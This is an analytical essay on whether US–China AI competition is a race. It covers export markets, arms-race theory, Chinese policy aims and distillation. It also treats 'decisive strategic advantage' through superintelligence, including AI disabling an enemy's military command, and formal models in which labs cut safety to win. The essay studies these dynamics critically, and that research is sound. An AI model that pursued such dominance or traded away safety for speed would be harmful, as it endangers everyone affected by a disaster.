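Export shares add up to 100 percent, so one seller can gain share only if another loses it, but all sellers' incomes can rise if the market grows. If American companies hold 80 percent of a $100 billion market, they sell $80 billion of AI. If the market then grows to $300 billion and their share falls to 60 percent, their sales rise to $180 billion, even though they have lost badly by Sacks's measure. Being early brings some lock-in for chips, but each contract renewal reopens part of the contest.

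Domestic AI adoption barely resembles a race. When a hospital in Ohio uses AI to read X-rays faster, a hospital in Chengdu does not become slower at reading them. The two countries' gains conflict only when their governments turn higher output into military or diplomatic power.

### Arms race, innovation race or rivalry

Hegseth's memo also uses the phrase "AI arms race", which has a narrower meaning among scholars. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies military AI, tested the phrase against a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace. Under that definition, two or more comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because they are competing with each other. Defence budgets normally grew by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, but in arms races they grew by more than 10 percent, and sometimes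 by 20 or 25.

AI spending was far too small to produce such growth. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. A 25 percent increase in that spending in one year would have raised the total budget by less than 0.2 percent. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition" instead.

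Budgets may be a less reliable test now. Scharre left out private investment because most of it does not go into weapons, but Hegseth proposes in his memo to draw on "hundreds of billions" of dollars of it. A military that gets its models from commercial companies could compete intensely without much of the cost appearing in its budget.

An arms race in Wallace's sense also has no finish line. Britain and Germany before 1914, and later the United States and the Soviet Union, kept spending more, often with little change in their relative strength. Such a race can go on until a country runs out of money, agrees to stop or starts a war. The race to the Moon was decided by the first landing, so officials who compare AI with both the Moon landing and an arms race are describing two different kinds of contest.

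Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI better than "arms race" does. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel threatened and respond in kind. The term applies even without runaway budgets or a winner. Scharre accepts that countries may be in a "technology race" to adopt AI across their industries. He also worries that the belief in an arms race could itself lead countries to skimp on testing.

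Other scholars object to how the phrase portrays states. *Narratives of Tech Wars* (Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann, 2023) cites Peter Asaro's *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* (2019) when it describes the arms race as a "lurid narrative" of inescapable, winner-takes-all competition. It describes a broader rivalry over markets, standards, influence and status. Status may be the part that most resembles a race, because only one country can be first.

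Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), also draw on Asaro. They object that the phrase implies that states care only about security and that the world is purely competitive. Economists use "innovation race" for companies competing to develop a product, but Schmid and colleagues find that term too narrow because it leaves out power politics. They propose the term "geopolitical innovation race", in which networks of companies, governments and universities compete for technological supremacy but also cooperate.

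They tested the idea on 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. The papers sometimes treated AI as a contest with one winner and sometimes as something from which everyone could gain. They combined security with growth and prestige, and usually presented AI as a technology for the whole economy, although one Chinese document mentioned "killer bees". This is good evidence that governments' aims were mixed, but the papers the three researchers cite date from 2017 to 2021, and American policy has since put more weight on dominance. The term "geopolitical innovation race" also keeps the word "race" for a contest that has no end point.

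### Decisive strategic advantage

The contest would have a real finish line if one competitor could gain a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for such a lead. Shulman (2011) had already argued that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military superiority, and that this prospect would tempt states into even very dangerous research.

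The case for such an advantage assumes that the laboratory with the best model will use it to build a better one, which will build the next one faster. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang on what people in San Francisco expect to follow. A superintelligent system might disable an enemy's military command through cyberattacks, or give its owner a scientific lead that nobody could close.

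A lead that hardly matters today could become overwhelming if AI systems improved much faster. If two laboratories follow the same path six months apart, and the ability of their systems doubles every year, the leader's system is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to one month, the same six months would contain six doublings, and the leader's system would be 64 times as capable.

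Copying changes the result just as sharply. If copying let the rival follow two months behind instead of six, the leader's advantage would fall from 64 times to four. The advantage would also shrink if progress slowed, which Arbel and Tokson expect because returns in technology usually diminish and because chips, factories and electricity would limit growth. If the doubling time returned to a year, a six-month lead would again give an advantage of 1.4 times once the rival had also gone through the period of fast progress.

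Evidence of copying is plentiful. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models and trained their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three, while the US was tightening its chip controls. The paper uses data from April 2026. Two months later, Sacks estimated a gap two to four times as long, so the estimate depends on who is measuring.

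A laboratory could make copying harder by keeping its best model secret. Rivals could not distil a model they cannot use, or learn from its release that a new method worked, but they could still steal it. Arbel and Tokson argue that models in the networked data centres of private companies are easier targets than nuclear secrets in government buildings. However, a thief needs enough chips to run the stolen model and keep improving it. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies, including stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, have stayed out of rivals' reach for decades because they depend on factories and on skills that nobody has fully written down. Computing power is more like these technologies than like an algorithm.

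Slow adoption is a further obstacle. Even a brilliant drone design is no use in battle until factories build the drones and soldiers learn to use them. Cyberwarfare is the exception because AI can be used there without factories having to build new weapons, and Scharre expects adoption to be fastest there. But Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so even a very capable AI might not remove China's ability to retaliate.

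Both sides can cite the atomic bomb as a precedent. Sam Roggeveen notes in the Lowy article that the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. But the American monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union built its own. Arbel and Tokson argue that to make a lead in AI permanent, the United States would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into submission. They think officials who mean this by "winning" should tell the public.

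If winning the contest over models brought a decisive advantage, that contest would be a race. But the case for hurrying exports would be weaker, because the United States would want to keep its scarce chips for its own laboratories. Export income would help pay for research, but only if it arrived before the contest ended.

### Jeffrey Ding and the gains from using AI at home

If AI resembles electricity more than the atomic bomb, its main effects will come from ordinary use. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues from history that a country's rise depends on how widely a general-purpose technology, one useful in most industries, spreads through its own economy. The more familiar account is that a country rises by dominating an important new industry early and collecting the profits. Spreading a technology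 through an economy takes decades and depends less on star scientists than on a large supply of competent engineers.

In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American manufacturing. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. In Ding's account, Japan failed to do so because American businesses adopted computers more widely.

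Scharre's figures on the industrial revolution fit this view. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7 percent in Russia. Doubling over 60 years requires growth of about 1.2 percent a year, compared with Russia's 0.1 percent, so a small annual gap compounded into a large one. Germany also industrialised after Britain and still gained greatly, which would be strange if the first country to industrialise took most of the benefits.

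The theory is awkward for the export case because selling chips abroad is a way to lead an industry, which Ding considers the lesser source of national power. When an American company sells an AI service to a hospital in Nairobi, the company earns a profit and Kenya gets the improvement in its hospitals. To use invented figures, if foreign sales brought American companies $50 billion a year in profit and wider use of AI at home raised American productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, the productivity gain would be worth about $900 billion a year after a decade in a $30 trillion economy. The gain from exports would have to be very large, or the gain from adoption very small, for exports to be worth more.

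AI exports don't always compete with adoption at home. Income from abroad can fund better products for American users, and an official can introduce a company to a foreign ministry without slowing adoption in American factories. Exports and domestic adoption do compete for chips when they are scarce, and for public money that could train technicians instead. Ding's argument also gives Washington a reason to care which countries it equips. Helping an ally become more productive may strengthen the United States, but helping China do so could harm the United States more than the sale benefited it.

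The theory may fit AI less well than it fits machine tools. A new model reaches anyone with a phone on the day of its release, whereas electricity needed wires and new factories. AI that could do the work of the missing engineers would also weaken Ding's point about skills. But most of the gain from electricity came from reorganising work around it, and a company that gives its staff a chatbot has not yet reorganised its work around AI.

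### Colin Kahl's divided world

In a later essay, *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), Kahl argues that the most plausible outcome is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which each country leads in different parts of AI and neither wins decisively. The competition is splitting into separate fields, and a lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. These fields include the best models, computing power, the technologies and standards that other countries use, and AI in robots, factories and weapons.

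Kahl writes that American companies make the most capable models and control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, while Chinese companies control about 10 percent. But the best Chinese models are already almost as good for everyday work such as summarising documents or answering customers. Kahl thought President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China made a divided market more likely. With those chips, Chinese companies could spread cheaper AI abroad and build it into machines, while American companies kept the market for the most advanced services. Beijing has since let in few H200s, so the decision has done less to divide the market than Kahl feared.

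Kahl's forecast could fail if one country gains a decisive advantage. If progress is gradual, seven times as much computing power might produce only a somewhat better product. If AI begins to improve itself quickly and computing power sets the pace, it could produce a sevenfold advantage in every other field, including robots and weapons. Krishnan seems to expect something closer to the second outcome. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025), he thinks the United States could build "an insurmountable lead".

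### Does the metaphor have to be exact?

Defenders of the word can accept most of these objections. Nobody expected the Cold War arms race to have a finish line, but falling behind in it still mattered. NIPP (2026), a conservative American defence think tank, argues that the "tech-race" comes from a political conflict in which the United States and China want different world orders, and AI is a means of gaining the power to shape one. On this view, the lack of a finish line doesn't matter, because the rivalry would continue whatever it was called.

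Critics of the phrase still acknowledge the rivalry. In *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, Diehl and Lambach (2022) reject the idea of a classic arms race but find the competition over AI clearly recognisable. A vivid word like "race" can also get a slow government to act. In *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, Quaggin (2026) reported that Congressman Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks had warned of China eroding America's lead. They could argue that delay is harmful without a theory of where the race ends.

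People can also accept the word "race" without supporting deregulation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and calls both "barely controlled".

The word "race" is good enough for saying that the rivalry is serious, but it is much less useful for deciding how much to give up for speed. Grace compares AI developers to cities that are each dragging a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can. No city knows whether its horse holds treasure or soldiers, and it can't find out from how fast the others are moving.

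A security review might delay an export of chips by three months. If the United States were in a race with a finish line, it could lose everything because of that delay, but in a market where contracts come up for renewal, the seller loses three months' income and perhaps the customer. Officials can compare that loss with the harm the review might prevent.

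## China's aims and the origins of the race narrative

American officials who call AI a race usually assume that China's leaders are competing in it too. In clips that Brookings (2026) played on a June podcast, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was second in AI and "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States could not lose "the AI arms race". Neither man said in those clips what China was racing to achieve.

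China could want a strong AI industry with customers at home and abroad, like the one it has in electric cars. It could also want to be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and use it to dominate other countries permanently. The case for exporting American AI requires only that China have the commercial aim, since a Chinese company offering free models in Kenya competes with American companies whatever its government thinks about superintelligence. The claim that action is urgent depends much more on the fear of permanent dominance.

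### The claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on the risks of frontier AI, examines that fear in a book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026). The chapter is about the story that China is racing the United States to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting geopolitical dominance. He concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this view and largely share it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

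Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is narrower than the chapter's title suggests. He calls the account of what China is doing now a fiction, but he accepts that the two countries compete over AI. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke called competition and rivalry inevitable for now. He also takes seriously the idea that superintelligence could bring lasting power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he finds it plausible that AI will one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

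A reader could therefore accept the whole chapter and still worry that China will start racing later, perhaps in response to American talk of a race. A story Americans made up about China could also turn out to be true, so judging it requires evidence about China as well as evidence about who made it up.

### How the story spread, 2017 to 2025

*When the Chips are Down*, an April 2026 working paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies and investors used the race narrative in Washington. Lu covers much of the same history in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article that draws on advertisements, congressional testimony, companies' submissions to the government and interviews with China specialists. The article presents what people said about China alongside what they wanted at the time, such as a contract,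 public money or lighter rules.

This method can show that many people who spoke of a race stood to gain from it, but not what Washington would have done without them. Because the examples are not a random sample, they also do not indicate how many people with nothing to gain gave the same warning.

The history of the race narrative begins in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS warned in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* of a contest at least as important as the space race. The same year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Lu cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American spy agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people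 at most mental work. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Military suppliers also cited China when asking for government spending. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States, and Alex Karp of Palantir said that either America or its adversaries would own AI. Both companies won large Pentagon contracts, and Palantir's were worth up to $10 billion.

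In 2021 a federal commission chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission, helped bring about the October 2022 chip controls.

Earlier warnings had mostly been about losing markets or military strength. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, important Biden officials became concerned that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. Two essays in 2024 brought this idea to a wide audience. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a group of allied countries build AI quickly, deny rivals the key chips, and offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote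 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He soon launched a fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Later that year, as Rendall and colleagues recount, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The next day, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the coming AI Action Plan, where its requests ranged from more data centres to looser copyright limits on training data. Opponents of AI regulation also cited China in their arguments.

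The new administration kept the race narrative but dropped much of the story about AGI. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology. Some officials now cited the race as a reason to sell chips to China, though the Biden administration had cited it as a reason to withhold them. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Lu of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

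Profit explains only part of this, because some influential supporters of the race narrative had no products to sell. Lu names Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. It funded the RAND Corporation and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and had close links to Anthropic. Lu discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also *Transformer*'s main funder.

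The race narrative can also help sell AI abroad. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that the race helps American AI companies win support from their own government and potentially from many others that want a chance to compete. An exporter can cite the race both when asking the US government for a loan and when persuading a foreign health ministry to buy quickly.

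### The "AI cold war"

Some writers use the stronger term "cold war" instead of "race". In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks searched two academic databases for the phrase "AI cold war" and reviewed 62 publications that had appeared by 2024, along with selected documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks. They trace the phrase to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. In their view, "race" and "competition" can describe ordinary rivalry, while "cold war" evokes military imagery and presents the other country as a threat serious enough to justify exceptional measures.

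Writers who accept the phrase have reasonable grounds. Most advances in AI have both civilian and military uses, software is harder to contain than missiles, and armed forces are investing heavily in it. Critics reply that Americans have exaggerated China's abilities and that technology companies and defence contractors benefit from the alarm. They also think talk of a race harms scientific exchange and pushes other countries to take sides.

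The charge of exaggeration is less convincing than it once was. One source in the review counted 61 notable American models and only 15 Chinese ones, but China's best models have since come within months of America's. The critics' historical comparison is stronger. During the Cold War, American officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out to be fictional, although the Soviet Union was still a dangerous rival.

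He and Heeks's search probably overstates how common such criticism is, because searching for "AI cold war" finds many people writing about the phrase itself and misses those who study the competition without using it.

The scholar Zeng, cited by He and Heeks, argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. Americans therefore did not invent the whole idea of AI as a national contest. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is stronger for the ideas of superintelligence and lasting dominance, which are much harder to find in Chinese policy.

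### What China's leaders want from AI

China's main AI policy is the AI Plus initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy. According to Transformer, the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost growth and cope with demographic problems. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher who testified to a House committee in April, lists manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, education and government services among the initiative's targets. Officials at China's top planning agency have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

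These comparisons resemble Jeffrey Ding's theory that countries gain most from using a general-purpose technology widely at home. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that it is unclear whether China's top leaders want it at all.

China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths" for AGI but calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, especially in semiconductors. Chan compares the chip effort to the Manhattan Project. If he is right, China does have a crash programme, aimed at ending its dependence on foreign suppliers.

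That purpose has a long history. According to The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Chinese reformers have seen technology as the way to save a weak country from stronger ones since the late nineteenth century. American military power in the 1991 Gulf War and Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013 each pushed Beijing towards greater technological independence. The essay also describes a second purpose, to watch and control China's own people. In Xinjiang, the authorities have fed facial recognition, phone tracking and biometric data into a system that picks out people for detention, an alarming use of AI that does not require trying to build superintelligence.

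Chinese companies' spending on AI fits a focus on applications. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. That is less than 3 percent of the $650 billion that, by Chan's count in April, the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend in 2026. But the gap is weaker evidence of such a focus than it seems, because Chinese companies have less capital, cannot freely buy the best chips, and might spend far more if they could.

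China's use of its scarce chips is a better test of how badly Beijing wants AGI. A government that badly wanted AGI but lacked chips could pool them in one project, and Lu reports no concerted effort to do this. Beijing also left about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong, which would be odd if it expected the first country to reach superintelligence to rule the rest.

Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has not behaved consistently like a racer either, since it repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

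### China's exports

The evidence that China wants foreign users is much stronger. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and that Alibaba's Qwen has become more popular than Meta's Llama. Developers in Japan and Africa build on Chinese models, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Qwen.

Releasing a model's weights makes sense for a company that is slightly behind and wants customers, but the owner of a model that was about to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to let rivals study it. American controls have also encouraged open releases. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) links the controls to Chinese work on models that need less computing power, which are also easier for a poor country's health ministry to run. Ó hÉigeartaigh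 and Loke expect government support for open models to continue because it brings China goodwill and a large community of developers.

Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are also expanding their cloud services abroad, particularly in emerging markets. Huawei's chip exports have less reach so far because AI chips are still scarce in China. That could change. Chan expected Huawei to produce 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, and their design makes it easier for developers to switch from Nvidia.

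China also wants to help set international rules for AI. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan that called for global technical standards. He also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, likely to be based in Shanghai. Such a body could give China influence over how other countries use AI even if American companies still had the best models.

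All this supports the premise that China seeks many of the same foreign customers as the United States. American officials want to make American technology the default abroad by exporting full-stack packages, and Chinese companies are pursuing much the same result with free models and cheap cloud services.

### Evidence of larger ambitions

CSET disagrees with the view that China has chosen applications over AGI. It finds that China has "by no means de-emphasized" the state-sponsored pursuit of AGI and is following several routes to it at once, including large language models, AI modelled on the brain, brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world.

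This finding weakens any argument based on the absence of AGI from AI Plus, because a plan about applications could omit AGI research that the state supports through other programmes. Applied work and AGI research also overlap. Chan counts robots as part of China's effort to put AI into factories and products, while several leading Chinese scientists think robots are the most likely route to an early form of AGI. A laboratory where human operators train robots could serve both aims, and it would be impossible to tell from its funding alone which mattered more to the government.

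Translation adds to the confusion. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An official who promises to develop it may mean a system smarter than people or simply one that works in many industries.

Some Chinese companies are less ambiguous. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have spoken of pursuing AGI, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba with Meta among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the race to AGI is between American companies, which is too simple if Alibaba has entered it by its own account. Still, a company's goal may not be its government's. Chinese executives need investors and talented staff as much as Altman does, so the suspicion that AGI is a sales pitch should apply to them too.

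Official calls for a competitive edge are also easy to find. The 2017 plan set the goal of world leadership, and the Chinese military has been preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare". Chinese military lawmakers and experts cited by He and Heeks describe AI-enabled combat as "a focal point in major power competition". These statements are good evidence of military rivalry, and a Pentagon official would be right to plan for it. CSET's findings show that the state wants AGI, but they do not show that it has a deadline for reaching it first or a plan to use it to gain permanent dominance.

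### Inferring secret aims

Rendall and colleagues say that China does not obviously appear to be racing for superintelligence, "at any rate in public". The qualification matters because a government would be unlikely to announce a secret programme.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that China is secretly racing at 20 percent, and thinks public silence about a race would be 90 percent likely if China were racing and 95 percent likely if it weren't. Hearing nothing should then lower the analyst's estimate only to 19 percent.

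Actions that require a sacrifice can be stronger evidence. The analyst might give a racing government a 10 percent chance of leaving 600,000 advanced chips waiting at the border, and a government mainly interested in building up its own chip industry a 60 percent chance. The estimate would then fall to about 4 percent. But a racing government might also distrust American chips, or expect a race so long that building its own chip industry comes first. If the analyst raised the 10 percent to 30 for these reasons, the estimate would be about 11 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why analysts should give more weight to what China does with its chips than to what its leaders leave out of their speeches.

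Public plans are still useful evidence about large programmes. Beijing cannot easily get thousands of companies and local governments to adopt AI without telling them to, so AI Plus is a good guide to what it wants from them. A military laboratory needs no such publicity. A secret attempt at superintelligence could also go unannounced, but it would probably need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than a policy.

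China's intentions can also change. Its leaders may think in 2026 that AGI is distant, then reconsider after the next surprising model. Current policy is weak evidence of how they would react, and a race that began then could move quickly because Chinese companies already have capable models and experienced researchers.

### Distillation and interested witnesses

Many Americans who warn about China would profit from the response to their warnings. Rendall and colleagues note that people with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition have exaggerated foreign threats before. That is a reason to check such warnings carefully, but people who stand to gain can still be right, and may know things that nobody else does. The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is an example.

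On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already reported large distillation campaigns. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In July talks, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

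American developers have an interest in accusing Chinese companies of copying their models. If copying explains the Chinese companies' progress, the developers look less vulnerable to competition and have a stronger case for government protection. But they are also well placed to judge whether copying occurred, because they can see who uses their models and how. Anthropic's claim that Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts is based on its own records, which outsiders mostly cannot check.

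Those records are much less useful for judging how much of China's progress the copying explains, because that also requires knowing what Chinese researchers achieved by themselves. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Chan takes the second view, though he calls the campaigns serious and worth preventing. He argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese papers. For example, DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the computing power and memory a model needs to process long texts, and another Chinese laboratory, Z.ai, adopted it. Chan also attributes Chinese companies' progress partly to smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

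Distillation is poor evidence of a race to superintelligence. Copying a better model is quicker than starting from nothing, so a company would have reason to do it whether it wanted to build superintelligence or sell cheap customer-service software.

How much distillation has contributed to China's progress matters more to American exporters than the motive. If it explains most of that progress, blocking it could widen the American lead and give a foreign health ministry a better reason to pay for an American model. If Chan is right, Chinese models will probably stay good enough to compete on price even after American companies close the fraudulent accounts.

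## The safety–speed trade-off: how competition can lower safety

Critics of the AI race worry that competition between American and Chinese companies makes AI more dangerous. Testing a model, fixing its faults and guarding it against misuse take time and computing power that a developer could otherwise use to get ahead. The safety–speed trade-off is the assumption that taking such care slows a developer down or worsens its AI's performance. Most formal models of AI races start from this assumption.

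These models show when the critics' worry follows from that assumption, but they cannot establish how real companies behave. Some of the same mathematics also supports the argument that the United States should race.

### One race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model, in which several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

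The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team that wins safely
- 1 − *e* for a team whose rival wins safely
- 0 for every team if there is a disaster.

Enmity (*e*) measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. A company can have high enmity without hating anyone if it expects the winner to put it out of business.

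Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

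*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. If Δ is smaller than *e*, it chooses Δ/*e*, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*. If Δ is at least as large as *e*, it can choose full safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader chooses safety of 0.5 with the same lead, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. The second team could then win by choosing safety of just under 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.3. It gains nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

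If both teams in this second example could commit to full safety, the leader would still win and both payoffs would double, the leader's from 0.5 to 1 and the second team's from 0.3 to 0.6. But without a binding commitment, the second team could cut its safety to just under 0.8 and win, which is worth more to it than 0.6.

The result depends heavily on how much the teams think they would lose by coming second. DeepSeek's quick answer to OpenAI's first reasoning model suggests that a team can lose fairly little by coming second. If enmity were 0.1, a lead of 0.2 would be more than enough for full safety. An official who believes that a rival's victory would mean permanent domination has a much higher enmity, and would accept far more risk to prevent it.

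### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random, up to some maximum. If the maximum is high, skill matters more than risk-taking, and the race is safer. The table applies their formulas to a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
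|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader is likely to have a close competitor. But adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With a maximum capability of 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

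More surprisingly, information can increase the danger. Two teams that know they are close in capability have good reason to take risks, while teams that don't know where they stand can't tell whether cutting corners would make the difference. But information can reduce the danger when skill matters little and enmity is low. For example, with the maximum capability and enmity both at 0.5, the risk for two teams is 78 percent if each knows only its own capability and 67 percent if each knows both.

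AI companies are somewhere between these cases. They publish test results for the models they release but may keep better models private. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles and are often misjudged. A company could therefore cut corners on safety to catch up with a rival when it is already ahead.

### Luck and desperate laggards

Research involves luck, so the better team does not always finish first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, and a number, called decisiveness, that sets how reliably the better performer wins. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 77 percent if it is 6 and 98 percent if it is 20. Cutting corners helps less when luck matters more, so less decisive races are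 usually safer. At very high decisiveness, the leader's safety is again Δ/*e*.

Luck also weakens the case for secrecy. In one of their examples, revealing both sides' capabilities makes the race more dangerous only if decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, both sides become more careful, and the safety gain is larger when they know each other's capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with two Cold War races. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed everyone that it was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev only boasted about long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union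 had only four. Both cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and the cases do not measure how much safety either country gave up.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study states that can wait until they understand a technology better before using it. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a very hostile laggard that is fairly close gambles on the technology, and the danger falls if it catches up because it no longer needs to gamble. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with known capabilities, by contrast, danger always falls as the lead grows, until the lead is large enough for full safety.

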